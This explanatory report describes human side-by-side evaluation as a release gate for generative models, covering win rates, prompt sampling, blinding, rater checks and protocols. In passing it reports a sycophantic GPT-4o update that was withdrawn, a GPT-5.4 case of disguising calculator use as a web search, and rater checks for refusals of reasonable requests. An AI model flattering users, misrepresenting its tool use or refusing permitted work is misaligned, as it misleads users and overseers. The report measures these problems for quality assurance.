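# Human evaluation as a release gate: comparing a new version of a generative model with the version in use

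## What a release gate is and why the current version is the yardstick

A release gate is a check that an update must pass before it reaches users. This report covers release gates for generative models, which produce text, speech, images or other content in products such as chatbots, translators, voice assistants and image generators. Before an organisation replaces the version in use, it can have people compare outputs from the old and new versions side by side, for the same inputs. If the new version does not do well enough, the organisation keeps the old one.

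### How the model behind a product changes

Chatbot users often deal with several models in a year without noticing. OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company released five major updates to it over the following year, all concerned with the model's personality and helpfulness. In June 2026, Moon reported an upgrade to the free model that ChatGPT users meet most often, in *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*. Five months later, OpenAI was moving the main chat tab to a version of GPT-6.2, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026).

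An update of this kind usually starts from an existing model. OpenAI takes a base model that has already learned from a large body of data and trains it further, first on good answers written by people or by other models, then by reinforcement learning. In that second stage, the model writes answers, a set of signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Engineers try many small adjustments to this training process separately, then combine the ones they want into a single model. That model is the candidate version, the proposed replacement for the current version, which is the one now serving users.

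The merging is a reason to test the finished candidate as well as its parts. Changes that look harmless individually can do harm together, as OpenAI suspects they did in a GPT-4o update of April 2025 that it withdrew within days. A candidate can also be better than the current version in some respects and worse in others. Engineers call each decline a regression, and regressions can stop a release. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the model in September 2026 after it "regressed in two areas", both related to safety.

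### Who compares what

The basic unit of the gate is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater judges which of two outputs for the same input is better, or that they are equal. Raters are paid or assigned to do this work and follow written instructions. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes the same arrangement for its search engine, where people see two sets of results, one with a proposed change and one without, and say which they prefer and why.

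The usual summary of many such judgements is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the candidate wins, with each tie counted as half a win. If the candidate wins *W* comparisons, loses *L* and ties *T*, then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{W + L + T}$$

If a candidate has 90 wins, 70 losses and 40 ties against the current version, and each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (90 + 20) / 200, or 55%. A win rate of 50% means parity, which can occur when no rater can tell the two versions apart, or when half the raters much prefer the candidate and the other half strongly dislike it.

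Besides raters, a release gate may involve expert testers, specialists who explore the candidate without a fixed list of inputs and report their impressions. Offline evaluation covers all the judging, by people or software, that happens before users see the candidate. An A/B test is a later, live experiment in which randomly chosen users get the candidate, others keep the current version, and the organisation compares how the two groups behave.

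Organisations combine these pieces differently. OpenAI's 2025 list of its checks included automated test sets and expert testers but no panel of paid raters. The company collected side-by-side preferences from users during the A/B test.

### Where side-by-side testing comes from

Long before chatbots, speech engineers played listeners two recordings of the same sentence and asked which sounded better, first to judge telephone connections and later to judge synthetic voices.

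In machine translation, direct comparison grew out of dissatisfaction with marks. At a yearly research workshop, judges gave each translation two marks out of five, one for how much of the meaning it kept and one for fluency. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports on a round that involved more than 100 judges and 330 hours of labour. Many judges the year before had apparently used the marks only to put translations in order, so the organisers added a task in which judges ranked translations of one sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. Judges agreed with each other more on the rankings than on the marks. The bibliography *Manual Metrics* records that Vilar, Leusch, Ney and Banchs argued in the same year for comparing two systems at a time.

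Google then used side-by-side judgement to compare the statistical system in use in its translation service with the neural network proposed to replace it. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a test on 500 sentences for each pair of languages. Raters saw the old system's translation, the new system's and a human one together, and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English to Spanish, the old system's translations averaged 4.89, the new system's 5.43 and the human translations 5.50.

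A smaller result in the same paper is closer to the routine use of a gate. An extra round of reinforcement learning had raised the neural system's score on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human reference, from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters saw no gain, scoring the system 4.46 before the extra training and 4.44 after. Google left that training out of its experiments on production data. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* concedes that raters could have missed a small improvement with only 500 examples, but the change would have passed on the automatic score alone.

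Web search has the longest series of published figures. *Evaluation by comparing result sets in context* (Thomas and Hawking, 2006) describes a tool that replaced a person's ordinary search page, showed results from competing engines side by side and recorded which the searcher preferred. By then or soon after, Google was working at a much larger scale. In the figures below, the 2023 row comes from Google and the 2016 row from Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*. The 2009 row is second-hand, from *An ongoing, never-ending process*, which quotes a talk by Google's Matt Cutts.

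| Year | Side-by-side tests | Live tests | Changes launched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 8,549 (ideas tested) | not given | 585 |
| 2016 | 18,015 | 9,800 | 1,653 |
| 2023 | 124,942 | 16,871 | 4,781 |

The 2009 figures are the closest to a pass rate because they count ideas, with roughly one launch for every fifteen ideas that went to raters. The later rows count experiments, and one change may go through several, so the 26 side-by-sides per launch in 2023 don't mean that 25 changes failed for each one that launched.

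### Why compare with the current version

The simplest reason to compare a candidate with the current version is that the organisation has to choose between releasing the candidate and keeping the current version in use. It can't make that choice from the candidate's score alone, say 7.8 out of 10. It also needs to know what the current version would score on the same inputs.

*CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents that a company retrains repeatedly, writes the rule as an inequality. The candidate replaces the deployed version only if

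$$S(\text{candidate}) \ge S(\text{current}), \quad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{accuracy} + (100 - \text{bad-case rate})\right]$$

where accuracy comes from simulated conversations and the bad-case rate from an inspection of the agent's work, both in percent. Suppose accuracy slips from 90 to 89 while the bad-case rate drops from 6 to 3. The score rises from 92 to 93 and the candidate passes, despite a regression on one of the two measures. Here equality is enough. Google sets a stricter rule for search and launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better. The yardstick is the same in both cases, but the burden of proof differs.

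The next reason is that people seem to judge differences more consistently than quality. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, tested this with six experienced assessors and the results that three search engines returned for 51 queries. Assessors either graded a single page on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect or saw two pages and picked the better one. When one assessor preferred page A to page B, a second assessor agreed about 75 to 77% of the time. Agreement was only about 66 to 67% for preferences inferred from the grades (A wins if it got a higher grade than B). Assessors also took longer to grade a page (a median of 6.3 seconds) than to choose between two (2.9 seconds).

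The size of that gap depends on an assumption about ties. Two pages often got the same grade, and Carterette and colleagues broke those ties with a simulated coin toss. If assessors would have agreed on more than about 80% of the tied pairs, the grades would have done better. The study also used six people judging web pages, so its result may not hold for a panel reading chatbot answers.

Still, comparisons plausibly work better than grades because judges don't need a rule for what each grade means. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that nobody had told their judges how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next. Many judges made up their own rules or used the scale as a ranking anyway. However, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) report that agreement between judges on pairwise translation comparisons "is not particularly high", and that judges who see the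 same pair twice often contradict themselves. The evidence favours comparisons over grades, but a handful of comparisons is not enough to rely on.

Private rules of thumb also make scores hard to compare between groups of raters. In Google's translation test, human translations from Chinese to English averaged 4.64 out of 6, while the new system's translations from English to Spanish averaged 5.43. These averages don't show that the machine translated better than people, because the Chinese sentences may have been harder or their raters stricter. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* mentions uncalibrated raters as a possible reason why human translations scored below 6. Yet in all six language directions, the human translators scored highest, the new system second and the old system last. When the same raters see both versions on the same inputs, the raters' strictness and the inputs'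 difficulty affect both scores about equally, so they have little effect on the difference between the scores.

### What a relative test leaves open

A candidate can beat the current version when both are poor. Meta's social chatbot is a mild example. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that before the chatbot launched in 2024, raters preferred each new version to the previous one, while its win rate against GPT-4o stayed under 50%. Comparing only with the last version also allows slow decline, since losses too small for raters to notice can add up over a year of updates.

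*TencentLLMEval* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2023) addresses the first problem in two ways. It gives raters four choices instead of three by splitting the tie into "equally good" and "equally bad", and it gives neither model credit for an equally bad pair. To measure absolute performance, it has raters score one model alone, for instance as fail, pass or excellent. This brings back the problems of rating scales, but they are probably less severe on a coarse scale that defines "fail" than on a five-point fluency scale.

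Side-by-side judging also takes more work when there are many versions to compare, since fifteen versions make 105 possible pairs. Hawking, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *New methods for creating testfiles*, found such comparisons invaluable for choosing between two search systems, inefficient for many, and impractical for tuning. The method suits a release gate, which compares one candidate with the current version, provided that a less laborious method has already narrowed down the candidates.

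### One update from training to release

Suppose a company's chatbot has ten million users, and its engineers have three changes ready: fresher training data, shorter answers and a better memory for earlier conversations. They combine the changes and train a new version, which becomes the candidate for release.

Software checks the candidate first. The candidate answers mathematics and coding questions with known solutions, then replies to messages from users' past conversations with the current version. Engineers strip out identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and let the candidate write the next reply. OpenAI uses this technique to predict how often a candidate will misbehave once released, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. *SAGE* (2026) describes a search product where replaying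 past queries revealed a 16% drop in a relevance measure on searches for companies before it reached any users. A language model judged the results instead of human raters, which made it feasible to screen up to hundreds of candidates.

Our imaginary candidate passes the software checks and goes to raters. On 1,000 prompts it wins 430 comparisons, loses 370 and ties 200, a win rate of 53% if each tie counts as half a win. But on requests for step-by-step instructions its win rate is 42%, because its shorter answers skip steps. The engineers scale back the shortening and train again. This produces a different model, so it has to start over with the software checks. When it reaches raters, its win rate is 54%, and it doesn't clearly lose on any large group of prompts.

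Expert testers then spend a few days talking to the new version. OpenAI calls this stage "vibe checks" and uses it to catch problems that test sets and A/B tests might miss. The company also runs safety evaluations, and a failure there blocks the release regardless of the win rate.

Some organisations add a shadow stage, in which the candidate processes live requests alongside the current version but users never see the candidate's output. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) describe this stage, and one warns that the early stages still give a poor sample of how a model will behave in production.

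The next check is an A/B test. Google usually starts its live search experiments with 0.1% of people, while Nie and colleagues typically gave each arm 10% of traffic for a week. Many ideas fail at this stage. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result, though that figure covers its product experiments generally, not only model changes.

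Our candidate does well enough in the evaluation, and a named person or committee reviews all the results and approves the launch. The company then releases it in steps, such as to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone, watching complaints and usage at each step. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), which draws on some of the same interviews as the 2022 study, found staged release at several organisations, particularly those with many customers. The stages can also depend on the type of customer. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 and 'Intelligent UI' in ChatGPT* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT users in October 2026 and to free users from the next day. Throughout the release, the company keeps the old version ready to run so that it can return users to it if trouble appears. This is called rollback.

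## How the comparison is run: inputs, raters and the judging task

The imaginary company's final win rate of 54% came from 1,000 prompts, the requests that users type or speak to a model. Another 1,000 prompts might have given 51% or 57%, and so might different raters or a different question put to the same raters. The company should choose the prompts, raters and question before the round begins, because afterwards it would be too easy to pick the prompts or the question that favour the candidate.

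### Choosing the inputs

Past conversations are the natural first source of inputs because they show what people use the product for. Williams and colleagues sample recent ChatGPT traffic so that every eligible user message has the same chance of selection. They use automated graders to judge the candidate's replies, but human raters could judge replies to the same kind of sample.

Eligible conversations come only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. OpenAI also excludes temporary chats, employees' conversations, traffic from business customers and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. If a candidate had become worse at reading spreadsheets, this sample wouldn't show it. An organisation with similar gaps has to fill them with inputs from elsewhere.

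Nie and colleagues describe how Meta, like OpenAI, strips identifying details from logged conversations before its raters see them. The privacy risk is greater when people do the judging, because a rater might recognise someone from clues that no filter would catch.

A plain random sample can also be repetitive. On Meta's chatbot, users talk to AI characters, and a few popular characters could dominate the sample. Nie and colleagues first drop prompts that closely resemble others. They then require at least 10% of the samples to be the opening turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter, and allow no character to supply more than 3%. They also balance region, language, the user's purpose, difficulty and conversation length. Meta uses this procedure to select both training data and the prompts for its automatic comparisons of versions.

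Tencent had people write the inputs instead. Xie and colleagues divided the uses of a chatbot into more than 800 tasks and recruited 50 people of varied backgrounds to write questions for them. The resulting bank has over 75,000 questions with reference answers, with more questions for more important and more complex tasks. Each evaluation uses a random sample drawn by task. Questions written this way are available before a product has any users and carry little privacy risk, but they depend on the writers' idea of what users want.

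Each language needs its own inputs. When Apple extended its models to new languages, raters found translated prompts unnatural, so the company collected hundreds of prompts per language from native speakers for automated tests, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). In its human evaluations, Apple used tasks specific to each region, and graders could flag wording that a local person wouldn't use, such as "soccer" in an answer to a British user. Apple was comparing its models with other companies' models, but the same flags would help catch a regression in one country that an overall win rate wouldn't show.

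Rare cases are the hardest to cover by sampling. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a question about a dangerous dose of medicine, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses far larger samples and automated graders, but still puts the limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages, and the company keeps separate tests for rarer failures. The designers of a human comparison therefore need to add some rare cases to the inputs deliberately.

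Adding them distorts the overall win rate, though the designers can correct for that. If group *g* makes up a share *p<sub>g</sub>* of real traffic and the candidate's win rate in that group is *w<sub>g</sub>*, then

$$\text{win rate on real traffic} = \sum_g p_g w_g$$

Suppose questions about medicines are 2% of traffic but 20% of the test set, and the candidate wins 40% of them and 54% of everything else. The raw win rate is 51.2%, and correcting for each group's share of traffic raises it to 53.7%. The corrected figure is the better estimate of what users will prefer overall, but it almost hides the loss on medicines. The company needs to look at the win rate for each group separately.

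OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports human evaluation results separately for three types of query. Testers compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, and the win rates were 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0%. A single average would have hidden the differences between them.

The last precaution is to keep the test inputs out of training. A candidate trained on the test prompts may beat the current version only on those prompts. Nie and colleagues keep the conversations they sample for evaluation completely separate from those they train on, and they refresh the test prompts periodically. Refreshing makes rounds harder to compare, because part of any change in the win rate may come from the new prompts. A sensible compromise is to keep a small private set unchanged and replace the rest.

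### Producing the two outputs

Both versions should get the same input, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation). Settings such as the maximum reply length and the randomness of word choice should match too. But if a release also changes the system prompt, each version should run with its own prompt, since that is what users will get, and the engineers have to accept that they are testing two changes at once.

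Small differences between the test environment and the live product can matter a lot. Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a web search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model was the same, any systematic difference had to come from the test set-up, which explained most of their largest errors. A release gate could run a similar check by having raters compare the current version's live replies with its replies in the test environment. If the win rate is far from 50%, the environment needs fixing before the candidate's result can be relied on.

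The candidate should also be the version that will ship. Apple compresses its on-device model from 16 bits per parameter to about 2 so that it fits on a phone, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, drops from 67.8 to 64.4. Raters who saw only the uncompressed model would not be judging the version that people use. Some of the human comparisons in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* used the compressed model.

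Raters shouldn't know which output came from which version, because they may expect the new one to be better. In a typical procedure, described in *DARC* (2026), the experimenters remove all system names and technical details, randomize the left-right order for each rater and comparison, and shuffle the items so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. The translation-rating tool in *Pearmut* (2026) shuffles the models by default.

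Random order spreads the effect of raters' preference for one side over both versions, though it doesn't remove the preference. Suppose that in 100 comparisons raters choose the left output four times only because of its position. If the current version is always on the left, it gains four wins, but with random order each version gains about two.

Raters can still pick up other cues when the names are hidden. A rater who has seen fifty pairs may learn that one version tends to use bullet points. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), replies appeared on the screen as the models produced them, so participants could also see which model was faster. Speed matters to users, but a company that wants raters to judge only the content should wait until both replies are complete before showing either.

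### What the rater has to answer

With a forced choice, the rater must pick A or B, so every judgement favours one version. But a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess can't be distinguished from a preference. This is a problem for release gates because successive versions are often close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, and finds a median tie rate of 21.1% among closely matched models. Without a tie option, perhaps a fifth of the judgements in such a comparison would be nearly random.

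A graded scale also captures how strong a preference is. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), participants compared pairs of images by moving a slider towards the one they preferred, and its position gave a score between −1, when they strongly favoured the left image, and +1, when they strongly favoured the right. This helps distinguish a candidate that is slightly better on most prompts but much worse on a few from one that is slightly better on all of them. However, as with marks, raters may use the scale differently, so one rater's 0.3 may be another's 0.8.

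Meta combined scores and choices when it tested SAM Audio, a model that extracts a chosen sound from a recording. Listeners heard the outputs of two systems, scored each from 1 to 5, and had to choose between them if the scores were equal. *SAM Audio* (2025) reports that scoring outputs side by side narrowed the margin of error by up to 20% compared with scoring them one at a time, so reaching the same sensitivity cost roughly 30% less. Each item took longer than a plain choice would have, but Meta could tell from the scores whether both outputs were poor.

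Pairwise comparisons can take longer than single ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 annotators judged paintings both ways, spending about 7 hours in total on single ratings and 108 on pairwise comparisons. Much of the gap probably comes from the number of possible pairs, a problem that a release gate mostly avoids because it compares only two versions.

Evaluators also choose how many questions to ask raters. Petrova and colleagues had participants compare chatbots on four specific qualities and name an overall winner. Only 10% of the overall judgements were ties, against 65% for "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The participants had picked their own topics, and most were looking for information, so they probably had nothing to judge on safety in many of the conversations. A question about harm is of little use unless some of the inputs could lead to a harmful answer.

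Asking raters specific questions reveals differences that an overall verdict hides. In the same study, xAI's Grok 3 ranked second of 28 models for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. An update that improved one of those qualities and damaged the other might barely change the overall win rate.

Long forms tire raters. When participants in *The urban right to AI* saw six criteria at once, they got tired and found the interface harder to use, so the researchers showed three at random for each pair. Every criterion was still judged, but in fewer comparisons.

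Another way to keep the form short is to ask for one verdict and tell raters how to reach it. Xie and colleagues list seven criteria in order of priority: safety, neutrality, factual correctness, following instructions, logical consistency, fluency and informativeness. A correct answer in plain prose should therefore beat a more fluent one that is false. Without a set order, raters apply their own priorities, and some may reward length or flattery.

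The wording of the questions also matters. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked raters which reply they would prefer in a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. They adapted these questions from earlier researchers, who had tried several phrasings and kept the ones on which raters agreed most.

On a form for a chatbot update, for example, the rater might see the user's request and two replies, labelled A and B.

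| Question | Possible answers | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can you judge this request? | Yes; no, pass it to a specialist | Specialist time for every request passed on |
| Does either reply refuse a reasonable request? | A; B; both; neither | Little time, since most answers will be "neither" |
| Does either reply contain a factual error? | A; B; both; neither; can't tell | Probably the slowest question, because raters have to look things up |
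| Could either reply cause harm? | A; B; both; neither | Extra inputs that make harm possible |
| Which reply is more helpful? | A; B; equal | One more judgement, which may mostly repeat the overall verdict |
| Which reply has the better tone? | A; B; equal | A panel that resembles the users, because tastes differ |
| Overall, which reply would you rather get? | A much better; A slightly better; equally good; equally bad; B slightly better; B much better | Training on what "slightly" and "much" mean |
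| Why? | One sentence | Time to write the reasons and time to read them |

The question about refusals comes from Meta, whose raters also look for stock phrases repeated across replies. Nie and colleagues kept those two checks throughout but changed the other questions as new failures appeared. A company testing a minor update could use only the overall question and the one about errors, and save the full form for a larger release.

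The order of the questions probably matters too. A rater who has just looked for factual errors will give them more weight in the overall verdict. Asking about errors first suits a company that wants careful judgements, but one that wants to know how users will react on first reading should ask for the overall verdict first.

### When the input is a conversation

Single requests are easy to compare because both versions receive the same input. In a conversation, every reply after the first depends on the earlier turns, which a person or a program has to write.

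The easiest approach is to take a conversation from the logs and have both versions write only the next reply. But the current version wrote the earlier replies, so it continues in its own style, while the candidate has to take over from another model. If the current version has been chatty for ten turns, a brisk reply from the candidate may seem abrupt, even though a user who had talked to the candidate all along would find it normal.

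Having raters hold a fresh conversation removes the old history, but a model that wins early turns can then gain an advantage in later ones. Smith and colleagues had crowd workers chat with what looked like a single partner. After each message, the worker saw one reply from each model in random order and chose the better one. Only the chosen reply became part of the conversation. If the candidate wins the first two turns, every model reply in the history is its own, and it may win the third partly because its new reply fits what it has already written.

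Meta's remedy is to continue the conversation from a randomly chosen reply, though the rater still records a preference at every turn. Nie and colleagues used this rule to compare each new version with the previous one before their chatbot's public launch, when they had no user traffic.

In a conversation with six replies, five come before the last one. With random continuation, each version writes an average of 2.5 of those five. If the preferred reply always continued and the candidate won a steady 60% of the turns, the candidate would write an average of three. Even with random continuation, one version writes all five in about one conversation in 16, but that version is equally likely to be the candidate or the current one, so the effect evens out over many conversations.

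Under this rule, raters often have to continue from the reply they liked less, which can be frustrating if it was a bad one. More importantly, the conversation mixes replies from both versions, which no user will ever see. A version that repeats itself over ten turns may look fine when it writes only five of them, because the other version's replies break up the repetition.

Petrova and colleagues found a different compromise. Their participants typed each message once, and the software sent it to both models, which replied in separate columns. Each model kept its own history, so neither had to continue the other's text. Every participant exchanged at least three turns, and the median conversation had six. However, one message can't always answer both replies. If one reply is a question about whether the user is vegetarian and the other is a recipe, "yes, and no nuts" only answers the first.

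The alternative is to hold a separate conversation with each version and compare the whole conversations. Smith and colleagues tested this method against judging each turn, using chats of six messages each way. Comparing whole conversations worked best when differences emerged only after several turns or concerned an overall pattern, such as the length of replies. Judging each turn worked best when one model's replies clearly fitted the conversation better.

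In the same study, rating one model at a time did well when the two models were similar in kind and differed only slightly in quality, for example because one was larger. This is often true of successive versions of a product. The study predates ChatGPT and used chatbots far weaker than present ones, so the result may no longer hold, but it is a reason not to assume that pairwise comparison is always best.

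It is uncertain how much a conversation history inherited from the older model distorts results. Williams and colleagues' work on misbehaviour gives a rough indication. If their test environment had matched the live product perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for their worst actual forecast. That remaining error includes the effects of both the older model's replies and changes in what users asked. However, they measured rates of bad behaviour rather than preferences, and style may be more sensitive to history.

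### Who does the judging

Crowd workers are the quickest to recruit. Petrova and colleagues, who work for the recruitment platform Prolific, recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour. The median task took about 15 minutes, including the conversation, so pay came to roughly £2.25 per comparison before other costs. They used a language model to detect one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

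With a large crowd of raters, a company can also compare the preferences of different groups. In that study, a model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older one. Age made more difference than ethnicity or politics. A company whose raters are mostly young could approve an update that its older users dislike, and the overall win rate would not show the problem.

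Trained raters cost more to prepare but can follow longer instructions. Before the main task in *DARC*, raters complete a short training module and score a shared set of examples, with feedback on how to interpret the criteria. Training suits questions that depend on a policy, such as whether a refusal was justified. But it also teaches raters to notice what the company cares about, which users haven't been trained to do.

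Experts are necessary when an ordinary reader can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, but they are slow. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had three engineers compare 40 pairs of plans and programs for testing AI agents. Each engineer received two hours of training, and a case took 68 minutes on average. If all three spent that long on every case, the judging alone took 136 hours. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts agreed with one another more than crowd workers did and detected differences more readily. The two groups could pick the same winner yet produce very different win rates, so a company shouldn't apply a threshold it set for one group to the other.

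Users are the people whose opinion ultimately matters, and they bring real needs to the conversation. But they choose what to ask, seldom check facts, and can judge a candidate only after the company has begun to expose people to it. In November 2025, for example, xAI gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users over two weeks and ran blind pairwise comparisons on live traffic. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model was preferred to the previous one 64.78% of the time, but it omits who judged the pairs, how many there were and how xAI counted ties, so the two decimal places add little.

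These groups work best together. Crowd workers can judge everyday requests, trained raters can handle questions of policy, and experts can take the small share of inputs that the others can't judge. Users evaluate the candidate after it has passed with the other groups.

### Tencent's two levels of checking

Xie and colleagues report that in 2023 Tencent already used one evaluation process for major releases of its Hunyuan model and a lighter one for day-to-day improvements. The models of that period are long out of date, but few developers have published their evaluation routine in such detail.

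For a major release, all evaluators answer 30 or more of the same questions, mixed in with their own share of the work. Most of these overlapping questions have objective answers that aren't obvious at a glance. If at least 80% of the responses to a question agree, Tencent treats the shared response as correct. An evaluator with more than three wrong responses goes on a list of suspects.

A separate check looks for evaluators who favour one model unusually often. For each person, Tencent calculates

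$$\text{GSB} = \frac{A - B}{A + B + EG + EB}$$

where *A* and *B* are the number of times the person preferred each model, and *EG* and *EB* are the "equally good" and "equally bad" verdicts. An evaluator who chose A 60 times and B 30 times, with 10 ties, has a score of 0.30. If the average evaluator scores 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, that person is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Anyone more than 1.7 standard deviations away goes on another list.

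Tencent discards an evaluator's work only if the evaluator appears on both lists. This caution makes sense because about 9% of careful evaluators would fall outside the 1.7 limit by chance, or four or five in a panel of 50. The overlapping questions can also count against careful evaluators, because the majority answer is treated as correct. If most evaluators miss a subtle error in a model's reasoning, the few who spot it are marked wrong.

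Three evaluators judge each question, and if they give three different verdicts, the question goes to an inspector. Evaluators can skip specialised questions, which then go to experts in the field. An expert panel reviews the affected samples if the discarded work exceeds 15% of the total, 30% of any major area or 15% of an important task such as coding.

The daily regime drops the overlapping questions and the inspectors to get results faster. It is unclear from the paper whether three people still judge each question. Either way, the results for small steps are more prone to error. This tradeoff is reasonable as long as a fuller check comes before a release, but it would be riskier for a company that ships its daily improvements straight to users.

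Xie and colleagues also estimate the cost. Fifty people who each judge 300 questions a day can cover 10,000 questions three times over in two days. Assuming a monthly cost of 6,000 yuan per person, they calculate 0.1 yuan per item, but their figures work out to between 0.7 and 0.9 yuan per judgement, depending on the number of working days in the month, and two to three yuan per question. This is still cheap, but in an eight-hour day it leaves raters about a minute and a half per judgement, too little time to check many facts.

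### Comparing images

Raters can quickly compare two images side by side, but they can easily confuse a beautiful image with the one the user asked for. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator, addresses this by using a separate study for each quality.

For overall preference, raters saw the prompt and two images, imagined that they were using the tool, and chose the image they would rather see or said they were indifferent. In another study, raters judged "which image better captures the intent of the prompt" and were told to ignore defects and style. For visual appeal, the researchers hid the prompt and asked which image was more appealing. Without the prompt, raters couldn't mark an image down for failing to match it, for example by showing two cats when the user wanted three.

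Separate questions showed that Imagen 3 led on overall preference and on matching the prompt, while a competitor, Midjourney v6, led on visual appeal. A single question about overall preference would have missed Imagen 3's weakness in visual appeal.

Some prompts were long descriptions, averaging 136 words, and pilot tests showed that checking an image against that much text was too hard for raters. These descriptions were captions of real photographs, so the researchers showed raters the photograph instead and asked which generated image matched its content better. Counting prompts have a right answer, which makes a count more informative than a preference. For these, instead of comparing images, raters said how many objects they could see in one image, and the researchers checked the answer against the number in the prompt.

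Each study compared two models on one question and one set of prompts, using 2,500 ratings, which Google found to be a good balance between cost and reliability. The interface hid the models' names and shuffled which side each model's output appeared on for every rating. Each rater supplied about 2% of the ratings in a study, or around 50, and took part in at most a tenth of the studies, so no small group could decide the result. In total, 3,225 raters of 71 nationalities gave 366,569 ratings.

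Most of that effort went into ranking six models against one another, which requires comparing 15 pairs. A release gate compares only one pair, so the same ten combinations of question and prompt set would need 25,000 ratings, or fewer if the company dropped some of the prompt sets.

Google came closer to that situation in December 2024, when it released an improved version of Imagen 3. Raters compared the new version with the old one on a single set of 1,600 prompts, again with separate questions for overall preference, visual quality and match to the prompt. The researchers then added comparisons with models of similar strength from other companies, and the new version ranked first on all three questions.

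## What standard protocols fix, and how far they make results repeatable

Suppose a company's candidate wins 54% of its comparisons in March and is released, and the next candidate wins only 49% against it in April. The April candidate may be worse, but if the company hired new raters or reworded the question about helpfulness between rounds, that could also have affected the result. A fixed protocol, meaning written rules for running every round the same way, removes most of these other explanations. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, argue that without consistent rankings across repeated evaluations, a company has no reliable basis for launch decisions.

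The choice of raters alone can change the results considerably. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate 200 images from 1 to 5 for how real they looked. Half were photographs and half were generated by Stable Diffusion. They posted the task several times on one day, with different entry requirements. Workers who only had to be adults with a good record on the platform gave the generated images an average of 3.81 and the photographs 4.78. Workers with the platform's "Masters" status gave 2.65 and 4.58. The gap between photographs and generated images doubled, from 0.97 to 1.93, for the same images. Having the same raters judge both versions of a model is therefore not a full safeguard for a release gate, because careless raters make real differences look smaller.

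### What to write down before a round

For a chatbot update, the plan might contain the following entries.

| Decision | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | Versions 12 and 13, each with its own system prompt and its live settings |
| Inputs | 1,000 prompts from last month's traffic and 200 extra ones about medicines |
| Raters | 60 trained raters, none of whom helped to produce training data |
| Task | The exact instructions, questions and answer options |
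| Workload | One rater per prompt, 20 prompts per rater |
| Exclusions | Drop anyone who fails two of five attention checks, before computing the win rate |
| Analysis | Count ties as half and weight each topic by its share of traffic |
| End of the round | Stop at 1,200 judgements, whatever the result |
| Pass rule | The required win rate, the largest acceptable loss in any major topic, and who may grant an exception |

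The pass rule belongs in the plan because people who want to launch tend to interpret results in the candidate's favour. Before the round, "at least 50%" and "clearly above 50%" are both defensible. Once the candidate has scored 51%, its engineers will tend to favour "at least 50%", because it lets the candidate pass. Similarly, the stopping rule prevents a team from adding judgements until the candidate happens to be ahead.

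*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) has a longer checklist of 20 questions, including what raters see, what training they get and how likely the sample is to detect a real difference. Researchers can answer most of them before collecting any judgements. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from language-technology conferences for 20 such details, counting any mention. The median paper reported seven. About half included the instructions to raters, and none included an advance calculation of how many judgements were needed.

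### Standards for speech, translation and text

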